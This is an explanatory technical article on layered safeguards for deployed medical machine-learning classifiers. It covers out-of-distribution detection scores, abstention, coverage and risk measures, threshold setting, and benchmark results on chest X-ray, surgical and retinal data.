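# Layered safeguards for deployed machine-learning systems: input rejection, robust training and output verification

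## How a deployed model goes wrong, and the three stages at which errors can be stopped

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Developers collect data with known answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then deploy the model on new data whose answers nobody yet knows. The model returns an output for every input, including kinds its developers never considered, because training gave it no way to reject an input.

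A *safeguard* is a mechanism that prevents or catches wrong outputs. Safeguards act at three *stages*. At the input stage, they stop unsuitable data before anyone uses the model's answer. At the training stage, they make the model less sensitive to changes in the data. At the output stage, they check the answer or hold it back. A wrong output that no safeguard flags is a *silent failure*.

### A chest X-ray classifier and five inputs that can defeat it

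A hospital might use a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays to move urgent scans up the radiologists' queue. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. The software shrinks the X-ray to a fixed grid of pixels, the network turns the grid into a single number z, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a value between 0 and 1. If that value is above a threshold, say 0.5, the software classifies the scan as pneumonia.

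The classifier can run that calculation on any picture, even one that doesn't show a chest. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained a closely related classifier on 78,468 chest X-rays and then gave it X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. Without an added check, its outputs separated these images from chest X-rays no better than chance.

Developers normally test a classifier on *in-distribution* inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same hospitals, machines and kinds of patient. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. Of the five inputs below, the first two are clearly OOD, the third differs less from the training data, someone has tampered with the fourth, and the fifth is ordinary.

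A photograph of a dog is *far* OOD, meaning it plainly does not resemble the training data, and the input stage should stop it. Wollek and colleagues consider photographs unlikely in a radiology department, where images travel through a closed pipeline. They describe a labelling mistake as the realistic case. A patient has several body parts X-rayed, staff mix up the tags, and the lung classifier receives a knee X-ray. If the classifier then confidently reports disease, the knee X-ray moves up the queue and someone with a collapsed lung waits longer.

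The second input is a proper chest X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training data. This is *near* OOD, because the ribs, heart and lungs look familiar and only the abnormality is new. In principle, it too belongs to the input stage. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, held four conditions out of the training data, including lung masses and collapsed lungs, and tested whether a range of detection methods could spot them. No method did significantly better than random guessing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) offers an explanation: a network learns only the features that its training task requires, so a scan showing a new disease that differs in other features can be indistinguishable from a familiar scan inside the network.

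The third input comes from a new scanner. The image has a different contrast or grain, but the relationship between image and diagnosis is the same. This is *covariate shift*. In symbols, with x for the image and y for the label, p_train(x) ≠ p_deploy(x) while p_train(y|x) = p_deploy(y|x). (Seasons cause a different shift. According to Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a pneumonia model trained on summer X-rays receives far more pneumonia cases in winter, though the disease looks the same.) Covariate shift should mainly be handled at the training stage, since a hospital that has just bought a scanner can't reasonably reject every image it produces. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test chest X-ray models on images from the same population sample as the training images, so they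 never measure what happens when the source changes. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to measure this.

The fourth is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Anyone claiming that a model resists such inputs must therefore specify a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change the claim covers, as measured by a stated norm. One common norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 2 grey levels out of 255 allows every pixel to change by up to 2 levels. The main defence is applied during training, though developers can also try to detect tampered images on arrival.

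The last case is an ordinary scan with a faint haze that might be pneumonia. An input check should not flag it, because the scan is in-distribution. Better training can help only to a limited extent, because the image may not contain the answer. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it lies in the data and more training examples would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as with the unfamiliar disease, and more data could in principle reduce it. The hazy scan is best handled at the output stage, where the system withholds its answer and a radiologist reads the image.

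### Rejection, abstention and how to count them

*Rejection* means stopping an input because it is unsuitable, before anyone uses the model's answer. *Abstention* means withholding a computed answer because it is doubtful. *Referral* sends either kind of case to a person. Rejection and abstention differ in the reason for stopping rather than in timing, since many input checks read the network's internal activity and so can only stop an input after most of the computation has run.

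Suppose 100 scans reach the pneumonia classifier. It answers 80 and withholds an answer on the other 20, and 4 of the 80 answers are wrong. *Coverage*, the share of cases the system answers, is 80/100 = 80%. *Selective risk*, the error rate among the answered cases, is 4/80 = 5%.

The two numbers have to be read together, since a system can usually lower its selective risk by answering only the few easiest scans. Withholding scans lowers the error rate only if the classifier is more likely to misread them than the rest. Suppose it would have misread 8 of the 20 withheld scans. It would then have made 12 errors if it had answered all 100, and withholding 20 at random would have left the expected error rate at 12%. The fall from 12% to 5% is due entirely to the *confidence score*, a number attached to each prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right.

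The usual measure of such a score is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case is whatever the score is meant to find, such as an OOD image for an input check or a correct answer for a confidence score. Perfect ranking gives 100% and chance gives 50%. Wollek and colleagues report 50% for their classifier without an added check. AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, but a working safeguard needs one, and developers set it using a *calibration set* of labelled data held back from training.

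Some medical models outline an organ or a tumour instead of classifying an image. The standard measure of success is the *Dice score*, the overlap between two outlined regions A and B, calculated as 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|). It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

### Three strengths of claim

"The classifier is 95% accurate on the scans it answers" can mean quite different things.

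In its weakest sense, an error rate is a measurement on a test set. This empirical error is the number of wrong answers divided by m, the number of test cases. Our 4 errors in 80 describe only those 80 scans and are not a claim about the next one.

A statistical claim does apply to future cases, but only on average and under stated assumptions, most commonly that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Under that assumption, 4 errors in 80 test cases put the true error rate between about 1% and 12%, with 95% confidence. Small medical test sets often leave a range this wide. Calibrated probabilities are also statistical claims, since 90% of the scans given a 90% probability of pneumonia should have it. So is the guarantee of conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Its *set coverage* is how often the set contains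 the true label, and is unrelated to coverage in the sense used above.

Statistical claims have two weaknesses. First, they describe averages, so a model used on only a handful of patients can do much worse on them than its true error rate suggests, as Varshney (2016) observes in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. Second, they depend on assumptions that may be impossible to check. To estimate how well a detector will catch unfamiliar inputs, engineers test it on unfamiliar inputs they already have and must assume that these resemble future ones. According to the National Academies report, nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

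A worst-case claim must hold in every case it covers, not just on average. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the model's answer on a given input: for model h and scan x, h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It requires no assumption about the distribution of future patients, but its guarantee is narrow. If the classifier misreads the scan, the certificate proves that it would misread every near-copy too, and the certificate is of no use for a knee or an unfamiliar disease. The National Academies report describes the kinds of change these proofs cover as highly restrictive and adds that the methods do not scale to large networks, so most of the evidence has to come from testing. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes traditional certification as having always combined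 proofs about the system with evidence from a large but finite number of trials.

### Where the scheme comes from

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four widely used principles of safety engineering. One is to build a chain of independent barriers, so that the second still works if the first fails. Hansson's example is the Titanic, which carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because people trusted its watertight compartments so much. He concludes that improving an early barrier never justifies weakening a later one. The three stages at which a model's errors can be stopped form such a chain, though they may not fail independently.

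In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles into four categories, which Varshney applied to machine learning. He defines safety as reducing both risk (where the probabilities are known) and epistemic uncertainty (where they are not) for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Ordinary training addresses only risk, since it minimises average error on the training data.

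*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard, such as the hydrogen in an airship. Varshney's machine-learning counterpart is a model that people can interpret and that uses only features causally linked to the outcome. *Safety reserves* are extra margins, such as the spare strength in a bridge. Their counterpart is robust training. Let θ stand for what the developers do not know about deployment, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) for the loss of the best model possible if θ were known. Robust training looks for the h that minimises max_θ [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)], its largest shortfall from the best model across all possible values of θ.

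*Safe fail* mechanisms, such as fuses and the dead man's switch on a train, keep a system safe when it fails. The machine-learning equivalent is the reject option, in which the model gives no prediction and a person takes over. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) notes that the person needs time to do this. There is usually enough time in radiology, but a system that acts within milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable manner. *Procedural safeguards* are all measures outside the model's core function, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings.

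Later authors adapted the categories. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judged that inherently safe AI was far off and concentrated on safety margins and safe failure. Mohseni and colleagues, who reviewed some 300 papers, restored inherently safe design as one of three strategies; the other two are performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. They treat procedural safeguards as a supplement that involves designing how people and the system interact.

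In *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra (2026) start instead from the parts of the system: input data, model and output. They cross these with three tiers of trust, which they call "layers", though these are unrelated to neural-network layers. The core tier covers sound data, model design and labels. The feedback tier lets users monitor and correct the system, and the explainable tier makes its reasoning visible. The table shows where each classification puts the same safeguards.

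| Safeguard | Stage | Varshney | Mohseni and colleagues | Zuluaga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Input | Safe fail | Run-time error detection | Input, feedback tier |
| Robust training | Training | Safety reserves | Performance and robustness | Model, core tier |
| Certificates | Training | Not listed | Inherently safe design | Not listed |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Output | Safe fail | Run-time error detection | Model, feedback tier |
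| Checking finished outputs | Output | Not listed | Not listed | Output, feedback tier |

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Varshney uses "inherently safe" to mean readable and causal, whereas Mohseni and colleagues use it to mean free of errors, or provably so, which is why they include certificates. Zuluaga and colleagues classify uncertainty estimates under the model because the model produces them, while the three-stage scheme classifies abstention under the output because a system that abstains withholds its output.

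The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and doubtful answers matters more. Varshney and Mohseni and colleagues both group the two together, though Varshney also gives the best argument for separating them. A classifier draws a boundary between images it labels pneumonia and images it labels healthy, and it is least confident near that boundary. This makes sense where training scans are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where sick and healthy lungs look alike. Where there were no training scans, the boundary's position is an arbitrary result of the model's design, so distance from it means very little. A knee X-ray can fall far from the boundary on the pneumonia side, and the model will then label it pneumonia with high confidence. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers will stop the answer for a hazy chest scan but not the one for the knee.

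## Input checks: file rules, image quality and scores of unfamiliarity

Before anyone uses the model's answer, software can read the labels stored in the image file, measure the image's quality, and calculate how unfamiliar the image is compared with the training data. Each check is more elaborate than the one before. A hospital might want all three because a knee X-ray can reach a lung classifier by mistake.

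### File labels and image quality

Medical images are normally sent in a format called DICOM, which stores the picture with a header of labelled fields such as the modality (X-ray, CT or MRI, for example), the body part, the view and the patient's age. A rule for the pneumonia classifier might accept a file only if its header describes a frontal chest X-ray of an adult. The rule takes almost no computation, and staff can see why it rejected a file.

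*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways in which a medical image can differ from the training data: modality, body area, view, image quality, acquisition and processing methods, the disease or structure shown, and the patient group. The header covers the first three and part of the last, but it cannot reveal a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray, which an age rule would block.

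File rules also depend on staff filling in the header correctly. In the mix-up that Wollek and colleagues describe, the knee X-ray is tagged as a chest X-ray, so it passes. Empty fields are also a problem, because rejecting them will stop good scans and accepting them will let some knee X-rays through.

A wrong header can also damage the picture, since software uses the header to orient and scale the image. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, imitated header errors, scanning artefacts and processing faults in 47 head CT scans. They then ran three kinds of segmentation network, which outline bleeding in the brain and give each outlined bleed a confidence score. When they multiplied all the intensities in a scan by 0.1 or 0.01, the AUROC of those scores fell to between 33% and 36%, which means false bleeds tended to get higher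 confidence than real ones. A simple check on the range of pixel values would probably have rejected these scans.

Quality checks use basic arithmetic. The share of pixels at the maximum value indicates overexposure, the standard deviation of the pixel values indicates contrast, and the sharpness of edges indicates blur. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) tests a signal-to-noise ratio on surgical probe signals, calculated as the mean of the signal divided by its standard deviation (μ/σ). A single number can only measure one kind of fault and can mislead about others. For example, blurring an image lowers σ and therefore raises this ratio, even though the image is worse. Quality checks also don't detect the wrong kind of image, so a sharp, well-exposed knee X-ray passes them even if the system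 was built for chest X-rays.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Catching the mislabelled knee requires an *OOD score*, a number that measures how unfamiliar an image is. Most of the scores below work with an already trained classifier. The classifier turns the image into a list of numbers called *features*, then combines them into one number per label, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits l₁, …, l_C into probabilities that add up to 1: p_i = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j).

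The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, max_i p_i, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and showed that it can mislead. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the maximum probability averaged 91%. Most real digits scored even higher, so the score ranked a real digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. The score can therefore rank images usefully even though it is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right.

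Softmax discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a chest scan has logits of 8 for pneumonia and 2 for healthy, and a knee has 4 and −2. The difference is 6 in both cases, so both images get a maximum probability of 99.8%. The *energy* score retains the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_i e^(l_i)

The chest scan has an energy of about −8 and the knee about −4, where higher energy means less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in two real images. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a familiar photograph a maximum probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are related by log max_i p_i = E(x) + max_i l_i. Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high maximum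 logit, so the two terms on the right partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy tracks how common an image is, because ordinary training pushes down the energy of the training images. The argument is weaker for unfamiliar images, since ordinary training includes none and nothing directly raises their energy. Another problem is that a trained network may give some labels larger logits than others regardless of the image. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each label's average logit, measured on in-distribution images, before calculating the energy.

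### Scores from the network's features

A network might have 512 features and only two logits, so many changes to the features leave the logits unchanged. A score that uses the features directly can detect those changes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They calculate the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction. For an image with features f(x), the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to class c is

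d²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score uses the nearest class. The formula measures distance relative to the normal spread in each direction. Take one class with two uncorrelated features, a mean of (0, 0), and variances of 1 and 0.04. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/1 + 0²/0.04 = 4. The point (0.5, 1) has 0.5²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25.25. The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, at 1.12 against 2, but it lies five standard deviations out along a feature that hardly varies in the training data. If the cloud really is Gaussian, about 14% of training images lie further out than the first point and about 3 in a million lie further out than the second.

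Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They took a weighted sum of the distances at several layers of the network, and they altered each image slightly to improve its score, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. They tested a network trained on the animal and vehicle photographs, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images and accepting 95% of the familiar ones. The plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, using several layers raised this to 91.5%, and both refinements together reached 96.4%. They chose the layer weights by training a small detector on validation samples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though they report that tuning on the training data alone worked about as well.

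Real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does not assume that they do. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training images' vectors, where the developers choose k. A large distance means the training data contain few similar images.

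To compute this score, every hospital that uses the model needs the training images, or at least their features. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) point out in *DIsoN* that privacy rules, commercial secrecy and the size of the data often prevent this. In their alternative, the hospital and the developer jointly train a new network to distinguish the new scan from all the training images, exchanging only the network's parameters. If the network can do so after a few rounds, the scan is probably unfamiliar, because a familiar scan is hard to separate from training images that closely resemble it. This method requires a training run for every scan, and the developer's servers must take part in each check.

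The *residual* score detects features that point in an unusual direction. Features of familiar images vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which together form the *principal subspace*. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of the feature vector outside this subspace. In the worked example, if the principal subspace is the first axis, where the variance is larger, (2, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0.5, 1) has a residual of 1.

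The residual takes no account of the classes, and the logits miss much of what is in the features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two. They multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that over the training images the result is on average as large as the largest logit, and add it to the classifier as the logit of an imaginary "unfamiliar" class. The ViM score is the softmax probability of that class:

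ViM(x) = e^(α r(x)) / (Σ_i e^(l_i) + e^(α r(x)))

ViM ranks images in the same order as α r(x) + E(x), the energy plus a scaled residual. Wang and colleagues built it because some unfamiliar images stand out only in the features and others only in the logits.

### Rebuilding the image, or estimating how likely it is

Other methods train a separate network only on familiar images. An *autoencoder* compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. This assumes that a network trained only on chest X-rays, for example, will rebuild a knee badly. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, note that this assumption often fails in medical imaging because networks can rebuild abnormal images faithfully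 too. A very short code loses detail from ordinary scans, but a long one lets the network copy almost anything.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. To test a scan, software adds noise to it, has the model rebuild it to resemble the training data, and compares the result with the original. This takes many steps, and the result depends on how much noise the developers add. Instead of rebuilding the scan, Abdi and colleagues add noise in five steps and measure how the model's estimate of the noise changes, since these changes should differ for unfamiliar images. Their method takes 55 milliseconds per image, against 940 for the rebuilding method they compared it with.

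*Density* methods try to estimate directly how likely an image is. A *normalizing flow* passes the image x through a series of reversible steps f, which developers train so that the outputs for familiar images follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the standard Gaussian and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. An image with a low likelihood should be unfamiliar.

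In practice, unfamiliar images often get a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that models trained on the animal and vehicle photographs could assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. Abdi and colleagues tested a flow called Glow on six medical datasets, using images from other datasets as the unfamiliar ones, and its average AUROC was 35.4%, well below chance.

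Part of the reason seems to be that likelihoods calculated from pixels often capture low-level statistics and accidental correlations instead of content (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*). An image whose pixels all resemble their neighbours can therefore get a high likelihood whatever it shows.

Another reason is mathematical and would apply even to a perfect density model. Density measures probability per unit of volume, and a region of high density can be so small that samples almost never fall in it. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent pixels, each following a standard Gaussian distribution. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with every pixel at 0. A typical sample has a squared length of about 10,000, so its log-likelihood is about 5,000 lower. Samples from this distribution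 would practically never come close to the grey image, yet a check that rejects low likelihoods would always accept it.

One remedy is to check whether an image is typical of the training data and reject it if its likelihood is too high or too low. A flow-based method of this type reached an average AUROC of 86.2% in the same tests by Abdi and colleagues. Lotfi and colleagues apply the flow to a classifier's features instead of the pixels, so the density describes content the classifier has learned to recognise.

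Graham and colleagues also avoided scoring pixels directly. They trained one network to compress each head CT scan into 1,573 codes from a list of 256, and a second to predict each code from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. The AUROC was 100% for every set of scans showing the wrong organ or made with the wrong type of scanner, and for the scans with rescaled intensities that the segmentation networks' own confidence scores had failed to flag. It was only 49% for slight noise and 55% for scans flipped left to right. Missing slight noise may be harmless, but missing a flip could be dangerous because the flip moves a bleed to the other side of the head. Heads are nearly symmetrical, so a flipped scan looks quite ordinary, and a correct file header would be better evidence of which side is which.

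### Training with example outliers

Developers can also show the network examples of what it should reject, a method that Hendrycks and colleagues named *outlier exposure*. They collect a large and varied set of images unrelated to the task and add a second term to the training loss. For a classifier, the total is

average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ · average of H(U, p(x′)) over outliers

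Here y is the correct label, U gives every label equal probability, H is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the network to label the training images correctly, and the second trains it to be maximally uncertain about the outliers. The aim is to make the network uncertain about other unfamiliar images too.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. Their second term penalises a training image whose energy is above a limit m_in and an outlier whose energy is below a higher limit m_out:

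max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

With limits of −20 and −5, for instance, a training image with an energy of −12 incurs a penalty of 8² = 64, and an outlier with the same energy incurs 7² = 49. Training therefore pushes the energies of the two groups apart. In the main experiment with the animal and vehicle photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score missed 33% of unfamiliar images on average for an ordinary network and 3.3% after training with outliers.

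A network trained this way learns something less general than the name suggests. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution to the energy version is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training images from the chosen outliers. Its energy changes linearly from m_out to m_in as the probability that an image belongs to the training set rises from 0 to 1. The examples don't determine the result for a scan that resembles neither group.

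The choice of outliers therefore matters. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method struggles when the familiar images are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle, and that random natural photographs did little to help a detector find defects in manufactured parts. Both problems are likely in medicine. Training on photographs of dogs and cars may help a network reject a holiday snapshot, but there is little reason to expect it to help the network flag an unfamiliar lung disease.

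### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold for any of these scores so that it accepts 95% of a calibration set of in-distribution images. With 1,000 chest scans sorted from most to least familiar, the threshold is the score of the 950th. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) states the rule for nearest-neighbour distances: the threshold is the distance at position n(1 − a) when the n distances are sorted from smallest to largest, where a is the chosen false-alarm rate. If the features in the Mahalanobis example are Gaussian, the 95% threshold is a squared distance of 5.99, so the check accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0.5, 1).

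Training images can't be used for this because their unfamiliarity scores are too low. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the closest match to any training image is the image itself, at a distance of 0.

This procedure approximately fixes the share of ordinary scans that the check will reject, provided that future scans come from the same distribution as the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration scans, the true acceptance rate will usually be between about 93.5% and 96%, but with 100 it can easily be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The threshold should not be too strict, because radiologists have to deal with the rejected scans.

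The threshold is chosen from familiar images alone, so a hospital that knows only its acceptance rate for those images cannot tell how many unfamiliar ones will get through. Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a single network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The check wrongly accepted 8% of the images in one collection of scene photographs and 53% of those in a collection of textures.

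Researchers call the share of unfamiliar images missed FPR95, the false positive rate when 95% of familiar images pass. Scores with similar AUROC can differ widely in FPR95. Replacing maximum softmax probability with energy raised average AUROC across six sets of unfamiliar images only from 90.9% to 91.9%, but it cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Readers have to check the definition, because Lotfi and colleagues use the same name for the share of *familiar* images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

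### Telling lateral from frontal chest X-rays

A classifier trained on frontal chest X-rays shouldn't receive lateral ones, which show the chest from the side. The file header should record the view, but a check on the image itself still works when the header is wrong. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) built such a check in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, using MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of more than 370,000 chest X-rays.

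Their method belongs to the reconstruction family and uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trained on frontal images. A GAN has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images look realistic. To check a new X-ray x, the software adjusts z step by step to make G(z) as close to x as possible. Once the remaining difference falls to a preset limit, the software applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. It rejects the X-ray if the p-value is below 0.05.

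With the best setting, the method detected 95% of lateral images and wrongly rejected no frontal ones, an accuracy of 97.5%. Two simpler methods reached 83% (based on edges) and 73.5% (based on the histogram of pixel values). A second GAN, trained on lateral images and tested on frontal ones, reached 92.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the preset limit. When Karimi and colleagues lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15, accuracy on lateral images rose from 82.5% to 97.5%. The best value was the lowest they tried, and they describe no separate data for choosing it, so the 97.5% may be optimistic. They don't report the number of test images. They claim accuracy above 92.5% across limits in the abstract and 100% detection in the conclusion, but neither claim matches their results, in which they missed 1 lateral image in 20 at the best setting.

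The choice of comparisons also favours the GAN. MIMIC-CXR contains many labelled images of both views, so the obvious alternative is an ordinary classifier trained to tell them apart, which Karimi and colleagues did not test. A GAN trained only on frontal images could handle unexpected inputs better than such a classifier, but their experiment includes only the two known views.

### Rejecting unusable probe signals in retinal surgery

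Jungo and colleagues worked on robotic eye surgery, where nobody can list the possible faults in advance. The needle carries a small optical probe that records about 700 one-dimensional depth signals per second. A neural network uses each signal to estimate the needle's distance from the retina's surface. If the signal is corrupted and the network still produces a distance, the robot could injure the eye.

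Their detector groups ten consecutive signals, about 14 milliseconds of recording, into a small image. It passes this image through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and averages the features in each of the network's nine blocks of layers. For each block k, the researchers fitted one Gaussian distribution to these features from 334 good images, with a single mean because the data have no classes. The score is the sum of the nine Mahalanobis distances, s(x) = Σ_k d_k(x). The data came from four pig eyes, three for training and one for testing.

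In the first experiment, the researchers corrupted between 0% and 90% of 2,000 test images in eight ways, such as adding noise, shifting part of the signal or covering it with a rectangle. Each detector rejected some of the images, and they measured the average distance error on the rest. With the Mahalanobis detector, the error stayed almost constant however many images they corrupted. Four alternatives did worse than rejecting nothing: the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance network's own uncertainty, a normalizing flow, and a Mahalanobis distance on the raw signal. A detector can increase the error if it discards good signals and keeps bad ones, because the bad ones then make up a larger share of the rest.

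The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of four of the eight corruptions. It matched the Mahalanobis detector overall but did worse on the four corruptions left out of its training, a small-scale example of the weakness of outlier exposure.

The second experiment used 258 real bad images, which the researchers had picked out by hand, and 258 good ones. The Mahalanobis detector again did best, and the trained classifier did much worse. The signal-to-noise ratio did better than in the simulation, probably because the faults people notice when picking out bad images also show up in simple statistics. Nobody could measure distance errors here, because a person cannot mark the retina's true position in an unusable signal.

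The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in surgery. If the researchers had corrupted 30% of the images, each detector rejected the 30% with the worst scores. In surgery, that percentage would be unknown, so a robot would need a fixed threshold, which the experiment did not test. Borderline cases were the hardest. The detector accepted some bad signals that contained retina-like structures and rejected some good ones in which a layer of the retina was unusually bright.

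## How much input rejection catches, and what it cannot promise

The Mahalanobis distance did best on Jungo and colleagues' retinal probe, but that covered only one device and one task. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods that can be applied to a trained classifier without retraining it, using 14 medical datasets.

### Twenty-four methods on the same medical images

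The datasets form three benchmarks, each built around one classifier. The first classifier sorts small crops of tissue slides into dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, and other tissue. The second names the instrument in a video frame from gallbladder surgery. The third separates brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. Each benchmark has images with covariate shift, near-OOD images and far-OOD images. In the MRI benchmark, for example, the near-OOD scans include strokes and tumours, and the far-OOD scans show hearts and abdomens.

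The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD images, in percent, for seven of the methods. The last column gives FPR95, the share of near-OOD images each method misses.

| Score | Tissue | Instruments | Brain scans | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 12.0 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 48.8 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
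| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 62.6 |
| Maximum softmax | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 91.7 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 92.3 |

Results varied widely around these averages. ViM separated the unfamiliar brain scans almost perfectly but did little better than chance on tissue. Maximum softmax probability was close to chance everywhere. The energy score did slightly worse, although it had outperformed maximum softmax probability on everyday photographs.

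Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the top result, 96.1%, may be misleading. Like Lee and colleagues, they used OOD examples to set the layer weights, and a hospital facing an unknown problem would have no such examples. They also tuned the other methods' settings on near-OOD validation images, so those figures may be optimistic too. The top-scoring method also seems to respond mainly to covariate shift. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse on a different cancer when all three were the same. It is the only one of the 24 methods that uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and these change with the scanner.

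A new disease at a hospital that already uses the model would look more like the second case. The 96.1% is therefore weak evidence of whether a detector would notice it, and Cao and colleagues' failure to detect four held-out chest conditions is a better guide.

The instrument classifier shows why scores based on confidence did so badly. On familiar images that it labelled "grasper", a tool for holding tissue, its average confidence was 79%. The researchers also gave it frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, showing instruments that were not in its training data. It labelled many of these frames "grasper" too, with an average confidence of 94%. Most of the frames lay near the grasper class in the network's feature space. The confidence-based methods had an average AUROC of 34% on this dataset, so they tended to rank the robotic instruments as *more* familiar than the training classes.

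Plainly different images were sometimes harder to catch. The far-OOD images for the instrument classifier came from cataract operations and bowel examinations, and ViM reached only 55% on them, compared with 81% on the near-OOD images. The features that distinguish gallbladder instruments may happen to have ordinary values on a picture of an eye. Light smoke, which surgeons produce when they seal tissue with heat, was also hard to detect, even for the multi-layer Mahalanobis score. It often drifted across parts of the frame without instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the features barely reflected the smoke because the classifier relied on the regions around the instruments.

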